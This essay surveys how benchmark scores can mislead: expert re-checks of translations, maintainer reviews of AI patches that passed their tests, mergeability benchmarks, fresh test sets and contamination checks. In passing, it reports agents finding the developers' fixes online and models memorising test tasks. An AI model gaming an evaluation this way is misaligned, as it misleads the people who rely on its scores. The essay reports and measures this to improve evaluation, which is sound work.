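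Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, re-checked translations from WMT 2020, an annual machine translation competition. For each of two language pairs, six professional translators marked errors in ten sets of translations, including human ones. They saw the full documents but did not know who or what had produced each translation. Most serious errors added five points to the score and most minor ones added one, so a lower score is better.

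| English–German translation | Rank by WMT's judges | Rank by professionals | Error points per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Human P, a free paraphrase | 10 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Tohoku, the best machine | 3 | 4 | 2.02 |
| OPPO, a machine | 2 | 5 | 2.25 |

WMT's English–German judges, a mix of researchers and translators, had ranked the paraphrase last, below all seven machine systems. For Chinese–English, WMT used crowd workers who compared each output with a reference translation. They ranked a human translation below all eight machine systems, while the professionals ranked it above all of them.

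The difference came from the raters as well as the method of marking errors. Freitag and colleagues had crowd workers and a separate group of professionals rate the translations on the same seven-point scale. For English–German, the crowd workers' average scores ranged only from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. The crowd workers gave nearly every translation a good score, so their ratings barely separated the best from the worst.

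Careful judging takes more work. Freitag and colleagues estimate that ranking translation systems reliably takes about 950 expert ratings per system for English–German and about 3,700 for Chinese–English.

Most automatic metrics agreed with the professionals' ranking better than WMT's human judges did. For the English–German machine systems, the average rank correlation between the metrics and the professionals was 0.64, but it fell to 0.12 when human translations were included. The metrics were therefore a fair guide to which machine system was better, but they would have been weak evidence for the claim that machines had reached parity with human translators.

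Researchers have since used expert error marks to train metrics such as COMET. A metric trained on crowd ratings could reproduce the crowd's leniency. The professionals evaluated systems from 2020, so their results are weak evidence of how today's translation systems compare with people.

### When scores are too low and when they are too high

A strict metric understates a system's quality when many answers are acceptable and the answer key lists only a few. This matters most when comparing systems that answer in different styles. On exact match, EMDR² led InstructGPT prompted with examples by 19 points, but it trailed by about 3 when people judged the answers. Among the more similar systems in EfficientQA, human judgment reversed only leads of less than 1.5 points.

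Lenient judging inflates scores when an output looks right but its errors take extra work or knowledge to find. The judge may have to look up a claim in a long answer, read the rest of a translated document or check whether a sentence supports a fact, even if the fact is true. A judge that skips this work will favour systems whose mistakes are hard to see.

A company that switches from exact match to a judge model should therefore direct more of its human checking to answers the judge marked correct, especially long and confident ones. The checkers need to know the subject and have the source documents at hand.

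## Maintainers' reviews of AI-written code that passed its tests

A coding benchmark counts code as a solution if it passes the tests. In an open-source project, the programmers who look after the code, called maintainers, also read each proposed change, or patch, and decide whether to merge it. They care about things that tests rarely cover, such as whether the patch is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated code alone. Their reviews of patches that passed the tests show how often maintainers would reject code that a benchmark counts as a solution.

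### METR's first review

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has run two reviews of this kind. The first, *Research Update* (2025), used 18 tasks from two large projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis, whose maintainers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task. METR then ran the original developer's tests, which the agent had never seen. METR excluded several runs in which the agent found the developer's fix on GitHub.

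The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its runs, give or take 19 points. METR's staff reviewed one patch for each of 15 tasks and judged none ready to merge. Four of these patches had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of the four had poor or missing documentation, and three had formatting or typing problems, although the agent's instructions included running the project's style checks. One also had a fault in its core function that the tests did not detect.

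One task asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a text and treats each emoji as a single character. The agent's version worked, but it was longer than the developer's, did not use an existing helper function, and lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to finish it. The average for the four passing patches was 26 minutes, about a third of the time that maintainers took to do a task from scratch. These are rough guesses by people who did not work on the projects, but they suggest that a patch can have most of the work done even if it can't be merged.

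Four patches are too few to establish a rate. If half of all test-passing patches deserved merging, four rejections in a row would still happen about 6% of the time. Both projects also have very high standards, and METR used a basic agent.

### Four maintainers and five models

For its second study, published in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the tests, for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The tasks were much smaller than those in the first study, as the original developers' fixes averaged about 17 lines, compared with over 500.

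The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them who or what had written each one. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged. It also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, the most common fault in the first study, because nobody had told the agents to write tests.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. For the AI models, the share of tasks with a patch the maintainers would merge was on average 34.9 points below the share that passed the tests. After METR divided the merge rates by the 68% human baseline, the gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. These gaps imply that the models averaged about 58% on the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 23% of their attempts, or 33% after the adjustment. So before the adjustment, the maintainers accepted roughly four in ten of the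 AI patches that had passed.

The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so it is impossible to tell whether the larger gap there reflects the project's standards or that reviewer's.

### Dividing by the human baseline

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, METR divides that by 68%, the acceptance rate for human patches that had been good enough to merge, and reports 50%. As with the insurer's chatbot, 50% is the share of the model's patches that are good only if all the human patches were good, the reviewers rejected good AI patches as often as they rejected the human patches, and they accepted no bad AI patches.

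If these assumptions are wrong, the adjusted AI figures could be too low or too high. The human patches were already part of the projects, so a maintainer may have recognised some and approved them too readily. That would raise the baseline and make the adjusted figures too low. But some of the human patches were old and may fall short of current standards. If the maintainers were right to reject them, dividing by the baseline makes the adjusted figures too high.

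The baseline also has a margin of error of about 13 points because it comes from 47 patches, and METR's intervals don't include that error. A baseline of 55% would adjust the model's 34% to 62%, and a baseline of 81% would adjust it to 42%. But the average gap would disappear only if the baseline were as low as 39%.

The maintainers' strictness about finishing touches explains some of the gap, but not most of it. METR also asked them how close each patch was to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way there. When METR counted every AI patch that met this looser standard as a success, the unadjusted gap shrank from 34.9 points to 23.8.

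### Why maintainers turned patches down

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or did not fix the reported problem, even though they had passed the tests.

The reasons maintainers rejected patches varied by model. They accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of 3.7 Sonnet's test-passing patches also failed to fix the problem. They accepted hardly any more from Claude Opus 4 than from 3.7 Sonnet, but many attempts that would once have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, and GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models in this respect.

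How much this matters depends on the user. In a forum discussion of the study, one programmer described merging every AI patch in a one-person project and fixing problems later, because speed mattered more than code quality. For someone like that, maintainers' reviews understate how useful the patches are, but the test score still overstates it, because some patches that pass the tests leave the bug in place.

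### Good fixes that the tests rejected

METR's main analysis re-checks only the patches that passed the tests and counts every failed patch as bad. To see how many good patches this might miss, the maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 tasks and found a valid fix for one task (3.7%). The 31 were not a random sample, and even a random sample of that size would be compatible with a rate of up to 19%. At that rate, about 8 more of every 100 attempts would count as mergeable, and the unadjusted gap would still be about 27 points. In METR's first study, all 11 reviewed patches that failed the tests had faults in their core function.

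This can be reconciled with OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, which found many overly strict tests. OpenAI reviewed only tasks that a strong model had trouble solving, and the overly strict tests it found affect about 10% of the whole benchmark. Its engineers were also judging tests, while METR's maintainers were judging patches. Many failed patches are wrong anyway, so they would fail even if the tests were less strict.

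A single benchmark can be too strict on some tasks and too lenient on others. If the lenient tests affect the score more, an auditor who fixes only the strict ones will raise a score that was already too high.

### One attempt and no feedback

The comparison with human patches was also uneven because each agent submitted a single attempt without reviewer feedback, while the human patches were finished work. Developers normally revise a patch in response to comments before a project merges it. A fairer comparison would use the developers' first drafts or let the agents revise theirs.

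METR objects to reading a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified as a forecast that an agent will resolve 60% of real issues on its own. It does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and it expects that better prompts and feedback could fix many of the quality problems.

### Had merge rates stalled?

METR also fitted trend lines to the five models' results. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, which would mean the benchmark was becoming a worse guide over time. But the standard error was 5.5 points, so the true difference could be from about −1 to 20. When METR kept only the models that led the field when they came out, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the trend went the other way.

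A forum post drew a much stronger conclusion from the same data, that language models had not become better at programming for over a year. Its author saw merge rates jump once in late 2024 and then stay flat. To test this, the author left out each model in turn and predicted its merge rate by fitting a rising line, a single step or a constant to the others. The constant had the smallest mean squared error (0.0100), followed by the step (0.0117) and the rising line (0.0129).

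This is very weak evidence. The typical prediction errors were similar, at 10.0, 10.8 and 11.4 percentage points, and there were only five models to predict. Each model's merge rate had a margin of error of about nine points even before the adjustment. The constant beat the step that the author had originally noticed, but with so little data, this method tends to favour the simplest description whether or not it is true. A flat merge rate would also hide the progress METR saw between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, when failures became less serious.

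Others replied that the newest model in the sample is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and that the sample mixes the companies' largest models with smaller ones. Several months later, many programmers had noticed a clear jump with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The author conceded that there might have been one, but said that people had reported such jumps throughout 2025 and that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for newer models. The lack of newer measurements is a good reason to repeat the study, but it doesn't show that progress had stopped.

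### Benchmarks scored on mergeability

Since then, benchmark makers have tried to build the maintainer's verdict into the scoring. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, released one such benchmark in June 2026. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers wrote its 150 tasks for projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each task. They listed the criteria for a good patch and marked those it must meet to be merged. A patch that fails any of the marked criteria scores zero. Any other patch earns credit for the criteria it meets, weighted by importance.

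Some of the grading methods are meant to reduce false rejections. For example, if an agent picks a different but harmless function name, a language model adapts the tests to fit. Other methods are meant to reduce false acceptances. The grader runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there cannot detect the bug. The grader also checks that the patch stays within its proper scope, and a judge model assesses the code's quality.

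One task is to write a helper function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if a programmer later changes where the helper sends its output, the warning will be split between two places. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero. Another maintainer might have asked only for a small correction.

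When FrontierCode came out, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores predict performance on an ordinary project only if its work is equally hard. They also aren't merge rates, because a patch with no blocking fault can still lose points for style. The share of patches with no blocking fault is therefore at least as high as the score.

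Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode's false acceptance rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, based on their own analysis of agents' attempts. SWE-Bench Pro is a weak comparison, since OpenAI estimates that about 30% of it is broken. Agents can also cheat by looking up the solution online. The revised version of FrontierCode gives these runs a score of zero, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

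Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. These are the scores of five of the eight models that Cognition compared on both versions:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

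The gap between the best and worst of the eight models grew from 11 points to 28, and SWE-2 dropped from third place to sixth. Models that look nearly equal under one set of merge standards can therefore be far apart under another. But the tasks also grew as the standards tightened, so it is unclear which change separated the models.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) also uses blockers, in 100 tasks from 87 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra lead there too, with 67.3% and 63.7%, though the difference between them is not statistically significant. Scores for the same models differ by more than 20 points between the two benchmarks. Nearly half the tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* come with control patches, including valid alternatives, lazy attempts and deliberate tricks. The grader has to classify these correctly, which is similar to a good human re-check.

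All these benchmarks rely on maintainers or other engineers to say in advance what matters. *SWE-CI* (Zhao, 2026) instead makes agents build on their own earlier code. Each of its 100 tasks covers part of a real project's history, on average 233 days and 71 successive changes, and the agent works through dozens of rounds. If its early code is hard to maintain, more tests should fail later. This could help show which of the maintainers' complaints predict later problems and which are mostly matters of taste. A company can also write its own standards into a private test. Tessl, a vendor of coding-agent software, does this with weighted criteria for each task.

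### Checkable tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR often describes a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In the March study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, but only about 8 minutes when the maintainers judged success. The exact figures are uncertain because SWE-bench Verified has few long tasks.

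Training may be one cause of the difference. Developers reward models for answers that software can check, so the models may improve faster on whatever software can check. METR raised this possibility in 2025 and returned to the subject on November 20, 2026, with a new set of evaluations by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

In the earlier evaluations, models' time horizons doubled every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has now added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring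 philosophical arguments.

METR (2026) found a similar contrast in a single model. It judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

These results fit the idea that scores on tasks that can be checked automatically overstate how well models do when a person has to judge the work. But the results come from research tasks and can't show how many patches from current models a maintainer would merge. Like the merge rates, the finding that no AI-designed evaluation was useful needs a human baseline, because researchers also reject many of their colleagues' ideas.

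## Fresh test sets and new domains

Researchers can also test a benchmark score by keeping the task and the metric and changing the inputs. The most informative experiments have two steps. Researchers first build a new test set by the original procedure, with the same kind of source, instructions and annotators. The new items should be about as hard as the old ones, so a large drop in scores suggests overfitting, meaning that developers have tuned their systems to the old items or trained on them. They then apply the same procedure to a new source, such as product reviews instead of encyclopedia articles, to measure sample mismatch. Without the first step, they couldn't tell whether overfitting or sample mismatch had caused a drop.

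### Four new test sets for SQuAD

By 2020, researchers had competed for almost four years on SQuAD, a reading test whose answers are phrases from a paragraph. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) rebuilt SQuAD's test set from 48 other Wikipedia articles on the original list. They used the articles' text from around June 2016, when SQuAD came out, and gave crowd workers the original instructions. They also made three sets from New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, and ran over 100 leaderboard models as their developers had submitted them.

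| Source of the new questions | Average fall in F1, models | Average fall in F1, people | Points gained per point gained on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, rebuilt | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

The human scores came from the researchers themselves, who had practised on 500 questions. Their scores fell slightly more than the models' did on the rebuilt Wikipedia set, so its questions were probably a little harder or its answer key noisier, and years of competition had hardly inflated the models' original scores.

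The results were different on Reddit and Amazon text. On the original SQuAD questions, the best model and people both had an F1 of 95.1. On Amazon reviews, people still reached 92.1, well above every SQuAD model, so a human-level SQuAD score did not predict human-level performance on customer reviews.

The rankings mostly held. The clearest exception was XLNet, which came first on SQuAD and on the rebuilt Wikipedia set but fifth on Amazon. On the New York Times questions it lost nearly 10 points of F1 and 40 points of exact match. Memorised test items can't explain these drops, since XLNet did well on new Wikipedia questions.

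### Accuracy on the line

Weaker models lost more points on Amazon reviews than stronger ones, but the losses follow a simple pattern on the probit scale. This scale converts each score to a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. It stretches the range near the top, where each further point is harder to gain.

| Model | F1 on SQuAD | F1 on Amazon | Points lost | Loss on the probit scale |
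|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 95.1 | 81.7 | 13.4 | 0.75 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 85.7 | 9.2 | 0.57 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 11.9 | 0.58 |
| BiDAF with ELMo | 85.9 | 69.2 | 16.7 | 0.57 |
| AllenNLP BiDAF | 77.2 | 56.2 | 21.0 | 0.59 |

Apart from XLNet, these models all lost nearly the same amount on the probit scale. Someone who had tested a few of them on both sets could have predicted that a model with an F1 of 90 on SQuAD would score about 76 on Amazon reviews. The same method would have predicted 86 for XLNet, over four points too high.

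*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 3,000 trained models on image tasks, plotting each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on new data, using the probit scale. A straight line explained 99.6% of the variation between models for a rebuilt ImageNet test set, and 98.4% for satellite photos from later years, scored on the worst-performing region of the world. Old and new types of model fell on the same lines.

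The pattern broke down on images of tissue from breast cancer patients. Models that were 95% accurate on images from the hospitals they had trained on were between about 50% (chance) and 95% accurate on images from a new hospital. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the correlation can even turn negative when training data contain both wrong labels and many irrelevant features. Evaluators therefore need to check the correlation on each new source, by running several systems on both test sets, before using it to forecast accuracy.

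Whether a ranking holds can also depend on the metric. *FA-Bench* (2026) compares systems that mark when each word in a recording starts and ends. By average timing error, one system ranked third of 14 on clean speech and last on degraded speech. The ranking by F1 barely changed, because one badly misplaced boundary can greatly increase an average error but counts as only one miss in F1.

### Old taggers on newer news

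For nearly 20 years, researchers compared entity taggers on CoNLL-2003, whose test set consists of Reuters news from December 1996. *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?* (Liu and Ritter, 2022) introduced a matching test set of Reuters articles from December 2020. While labelling it, Liu and Ritter also relabelled some of the old articles by the same rules. Their labels agreed closely with the originals (an F1 of 95.5), so a different labelling style can't explain large drops in score on the new set.

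They trained more than 20 models on the old training data and tested them on both sets. Relative to the old scores, changes in F1 ranged from a 20% fall to a 1% rise, and the ranking shifted much more than SQuAD's. T5-Large climbed 11 places and Stanza dropped eight.

Liu and Ritter tested two explanations, overfitting to the old test set and outdated training text. Overfitting should have lowered scores on other articles from the same period, but most models did slightly better when Liu and Ritter reshuffled the old data into new training and test sets. The age of the text that models had learned from mattered more. ELMo, a component that represents words in context, had learned from news up to 2011. After they retrained it on news from 2016 to 2019, the F1 of the tagger that used it rose from 87.1 to 90.8 on the 2020 articles and barely changed on the old ones.

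On average, each one-point gain on the old test corresponded to a 2.7-point gain on the new one. The benchmark had therefore understated the field's progress, even though it poorly predicted which of two taggers would do better on current news.

### Speech recognition on the telephone

In 2020 the best published word error rates were 5% on Switchboard and 9% on CallHome, two benchmarks of recorded phone conversations. *WER we are and WER we think we are* (Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues, 2020) tested three commercial speech recognisers on both benchmarks and on 50 real call-centre conversations.

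| Recogniser | Switchboard | CallHome | Call centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6% | 17.7% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 11.5% | 18.6% | 19.2% |
| 3 | 10.2% | 15.9% | 16.5% |

The published error rate of 5% on Switchboard was less than a third of the rate on real calls, but much of that gap was already there when the commercial recognisers were tested on Switchboard itself. Researchers usually give their systems speech that is already cut into segments, and train them on similar conversations. The commercial recognisers had to find the speech in five-minute stretches of audio and relied on general models of language. Each recogniser's error rate on CallHome was within a point of its rate on real calls. Recogniser 3 was the best on every set, while the other two were almost tied on Switchboard and ranked in the opposite order on the calls. For legal reasons, Szymański and colleagues could not name the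 recognisers or release the recordings, so nobody else can repeat the test.

Error rates also vary between speakers. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, matching the clips by length and by the speaker's age and gender. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's recogniser was the best for both groups (27% and 15%) and Apple's the worst (45% and 23%). A buyer could have chosen the most accurate product from tests on white speakers alone, but would have badly underestimated its error rate for Black customers. The gap was equally large when both groups said the same short phrases, which suggests that the recognisers had trouble with pronunciation, not with vocabulary or grammar.

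### Current recognisers and voice agents

Speech recognisers have improved since 2020, but their results are still uneven. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven, including Gemini 3 Pro and Whisper Large V3, in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The average error rate was 5.7% on clean recordings of people reading aloud, but 15% to 20% on conversations, depending on the language. For English utterances of fewer than six words, such as "stop" or "next", error rates ranged from 39% to 74% across the recognisers. Human listeners got only 4.7% of the words wrong in samples from the benchmark, so the speech was mostly clear.

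The rankings also changed with the test conditions. Qwen2-Audio had the highest error rate of the seven on accented English (6.8%) but the lowest on regional accents of Mandarin (7.5%, against 38% for the next best). Gemini 3 Pro was the best on English-speaking children and the worst on short English utterances. Tay and colleagues, who work at the voice-AI company Boson AI, chose conditions they expected to be difficult, so these figures don't predict error rates on an average call.

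Test makers can't rely on software-generated speech in place of real recordings. Whisper's error rate was 3.7% on synthetic children's voices and 21.7% on real children saying the same things. The synthetic voices lacked the hesitations and unsteady pronunciation of real ones.

Public leaderboards cover little of this variety. According to *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026), the Open ASR Leaderboard compares 86 recognisers on twelve datasets but has no track for noisy or telephone audio, and its makers can't rule out contamination. Conditions in practice can be far worse. *Decoding disparities*, a study of home-care nurses talking with patients, found average word error rates of 59% for Amazon's general recogniser, 62% for its medical version and 84% for Whisper.

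Speech recognisers often miss the words that matter most. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that errors in telecom and retail conversations fell mainly on names, numbers and email addresses. Voice agents often misheard phone numbers even when customers gave them in the format requested, and then had to ask again or pass the call to a person. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of medical uses, cites tests in which Google and Amazon systems got sounds such as "mm-hm" (yes) and "uh-uh" (no) wrong over 90% of the time. One remedy is to score the important words separately, as *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) does by reporting an error rate for sums of money alongside the overall rate.

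A voice agent also has to act on what it hears. On the customer service tasks in *τ-Voice* (2026), GPT-5 completed 85% when it worked in text. The best voice agent completed 51% with studio-quality audio and 38% with realistic audio, so most of the gap was present even without noise or accents. GPT-4.1, an older text model that does not reason at length before answering, completed 54%, so much of the gap may come from weaker reasoning in the voice agents. A company that picks a voice agent by its text model's score could badly overestimate how many calls it will resolve.

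### Detecting contamination

A system may also do worse on fresh items because the old ones were in its training data. Developers can search that data for passages from the test set, although simple searches miss paraphrases. Outsiders need indirect methods, such as rewording the questions, changing the numbers in them, measuring the probability a model assigns to the test's exact text, or asking the model to recite it. They can also compare scores on two sets of questions. Three models on the SQuAD leaderboard scored unusually well on the public practice questions compared with the hidden test questions, and their developers turned out to have trained them on the practice questions.

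*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known controlled test. The researchers' company, Scale AI, paid people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models. The writers matched GSM8K in the number of steps per problem, and the researchers then selected problems so that the sizes of the answers also matched.

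They checked in three ways that the new problems were no harder:

- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would succeed 20% of the time.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones.
- Two models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8K came out, did about equally well on both sets, although this check is weak because such early models solve few problems of either kind.

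Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, while the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to drop more, which suggests memorisation, but differences in that probability explained only about a third of the variation in the drop.

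A contaminated model can still be capable. Phi-2's accuracy dropped by 6%, yet it solved over half of the new problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral kept the test out of that model's training data alone. They think it more likely that strong models learn to solve such problems whether or not they have seen the test. A small drop therefore doesn't prove that the training data were clean.

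OpenAI looked for direct evidence of memorisation in its 2026 analysis of SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark with many flawed tests. For each task, it used GPT-5 to prompt three other models for up to 15 turns, varying the prompts to draw out details of the task. A judge model graded how much each model's answers revealed, and another model checked that GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed too much. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a fragment of the problem report. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task and its fix from the task's ID alone.

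This shows that the models had been trained on some of the tasks or their solutions, but not how much that raised their scores. OpenAI published examples but didn't report the share of tasks affected. Some of the knowledge may also have come from ordinary sources. In one Django task, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter from Django's release notes that the task didn't mention. A Django developer might remember those notes too, but neither the developer nor the model could recall release notes for a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

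### Contamination or a harder sample?

When scores fall on a fresh test set, researchers should first check whether people also do worse on it. If they do, the new items are probably harder or their answer key is worse. Researchers can make the same comparison using models that can't have seen the old test, provided those models can solve a fair share of it.

Comparing models also helps separate the effect of harder items from that of contamination. Harder items lower every model's score in a regular way, while contamination causes an extra drop on the fresh test only for models that saw the original. Suppose several models known to be clean fall from 88% to 84%, while a suspect model falls from 90% to 78%. The probit method predicts that a clean model that had scored 90% would fall to about 86%. Harder items therefore explain about four points of the suspect model's 12-point drop, leaving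 about eight unexplained.

Those eight points aren't necessarily due to contamination. XLNet also fell well below the line on Amazon reviews, though it had shown no sign of overfitting on new Wikipedia questions. The comparison works best when the new items come from the original source, and it fails if every available model was trained on the old test. In that case, researchers can check whether a model does better on benchmark items it can reproduce verbatim than on equally hard ones it can't.

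### What people ask and what benchmarks test

Even a newly rebuilt, uncontaminated test set may cover the wrong tasks. In *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, Miller and Tang (2025) compared leading developers' reported benchmarks with data on over four million prompts to Claude, which Anthropic had sorted by work task. Miller and Tang assigned each of the 100 most common tasks, which accounted for just over half of all use, to one or more of six kinds of help.

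| Kind of help | Share of use within the top 100 tasks | Benchmarks found |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | Yes |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% | None |
| Writing and ideas | 25.5% | Only in a wider search |
| Finding information | 16.6% | Yes |
| Summarising | 16.6% | Yes |
| Structuring data | 4.0% | None |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one task can involve several kinds of help. Two researchers made these judgements. Someone else might classify fixing software as technical assistance only, which would make the gap for reviewing work look smaller. The search dates from 2025, so it misses newer benchmarks.

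Benchmarks can test a subject heavily and still cover parts of it thinly. When Diddee and colleagues used their tool to search for test items on programming in Go instead of Python, they found far fewer relevant ones.

No public log shows what people in general ask. WildChat, the largest at 1,039,785 conversations (*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, 2026), runs from April 2023 to May 2024 and covers mainly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its users got free access through a website popular with AI developers, in return for sharing their conversations. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) warns that these users were probably more interested in technology than most people.

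Logs from other products are quite different from WildChat. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) finds that LMSYS-chat-1M, a log from a site where people go to test models, has shorter conversations than WildChat and more odd and poorly defined requests. *Search Arena* (2025) reports that WildChat prompts are on average about ten times as long as those people typed into chatbots with web search. Benchmark makers may also use only some of the prompts in a log. WildBench, for example, uses challenging questions from WildChat (*Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, 2026), so its scores don't estimate how well a model handles typical ones.

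### Reweighting a test set to the live mix

A company that logs its users' requests can reweight a benchmark's scores by request type to match the mix it receives, but it must first decide whether to count messages or users. Miller and Tang cite a survey in which 88% of employees who used AI at work had non-technical jobs, yet technical requests dominate the Claude data, perhaps because programmers send more messages. If so, counting users instead of messages would shift weight from programmers' needs to everyone else's.

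Reweighting gives a less precise result when the benchmark has few items of a type common in live use. Suppose a coding benchmark has 950 Python tasks, of which a model solves 80%, and 50 Go tasks, of which it solves 70%. Its overall score is 79.5%, give or take 2.5 points. For a company whose work is 60% Go, the reweighted score is 74%, but the margin of error grows to almost 8 points because the estimate depends mostly on 50 tasks. If the benchmark had no Go tasks, reweighting could not supply a Go score.

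Reweighting also can't correct for differences within a type of question. A question about a name may be easy in an encyclopedia article and hard in a rambling product review. Miller, Krauth and colleagues reweighted the original scores to try to explain the drops on their new SQuAD sets. They did this by type of answer, by how far the question's grammar differed from the text's, and by the reasoning required. The first two explained only a small part of the drops, and the third almost nothing. Tahri, Bochnakian and colleagues (2023), in *Transitioning from benchmarks to a real-world case of information-seeking in Scientific Publications*, similarly warn that benchmarks can hide problems even when they appear to represent the task faithfully. Their example is a search for papers on vitamin B and health, judged by experts.

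Reweighting also does not remove contamination or errors in the answer key and the metric. A company that can afford some labelling may do better to draw a few hundred of its own live inputs at random and have experts write the answers. With 300 inputs, it can measure the accuracy of a system that is right 80% of the time to within about 4.5 percentage points. It can draw a new sample when its customers, products or phone lines change.

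## Correlations between benchmark scores and other outcomes across models

Researchers can test whether models that score higher on a benchmark also do better elsewhere by running many models on the benchmark and comparing their scores with a measure outside it, such as users' preferences or accuracy on patient records. Each model is one data point, so a study of eight models has a sample size of eight, even if the benchmark has 10,000 questions.

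Most of these studies compare rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Kendall's tau uses the same scale but is based on the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order. If there are no ties, that share is (1 + tau) ÷ 2, so a tau of 0.5 means the rankings agree on 75% of pairs.

A high correlation may only show that some models are better than others at nearly everything. To see whether a benchmark helps predict an outcome beyond what general ability predicts, researchers can remove the effect of general ability from both the benchmark scores and the outcome, then check whether a correlation remains. They can also predict the outcome for models they left out of the calculation, with and without the benchmark scores, and compare the errors.

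### The common factor

Models that score high on one benchmark usually score high on others. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a July 2026 leaderboard covering twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had all twelve scores. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. A single component, in effect a weighted average of the twelve scores, accounted for 79.4% of the variation. Psychologists found the same pattern in people's scores on mental tests over a century ago and called the shared part a general factor.

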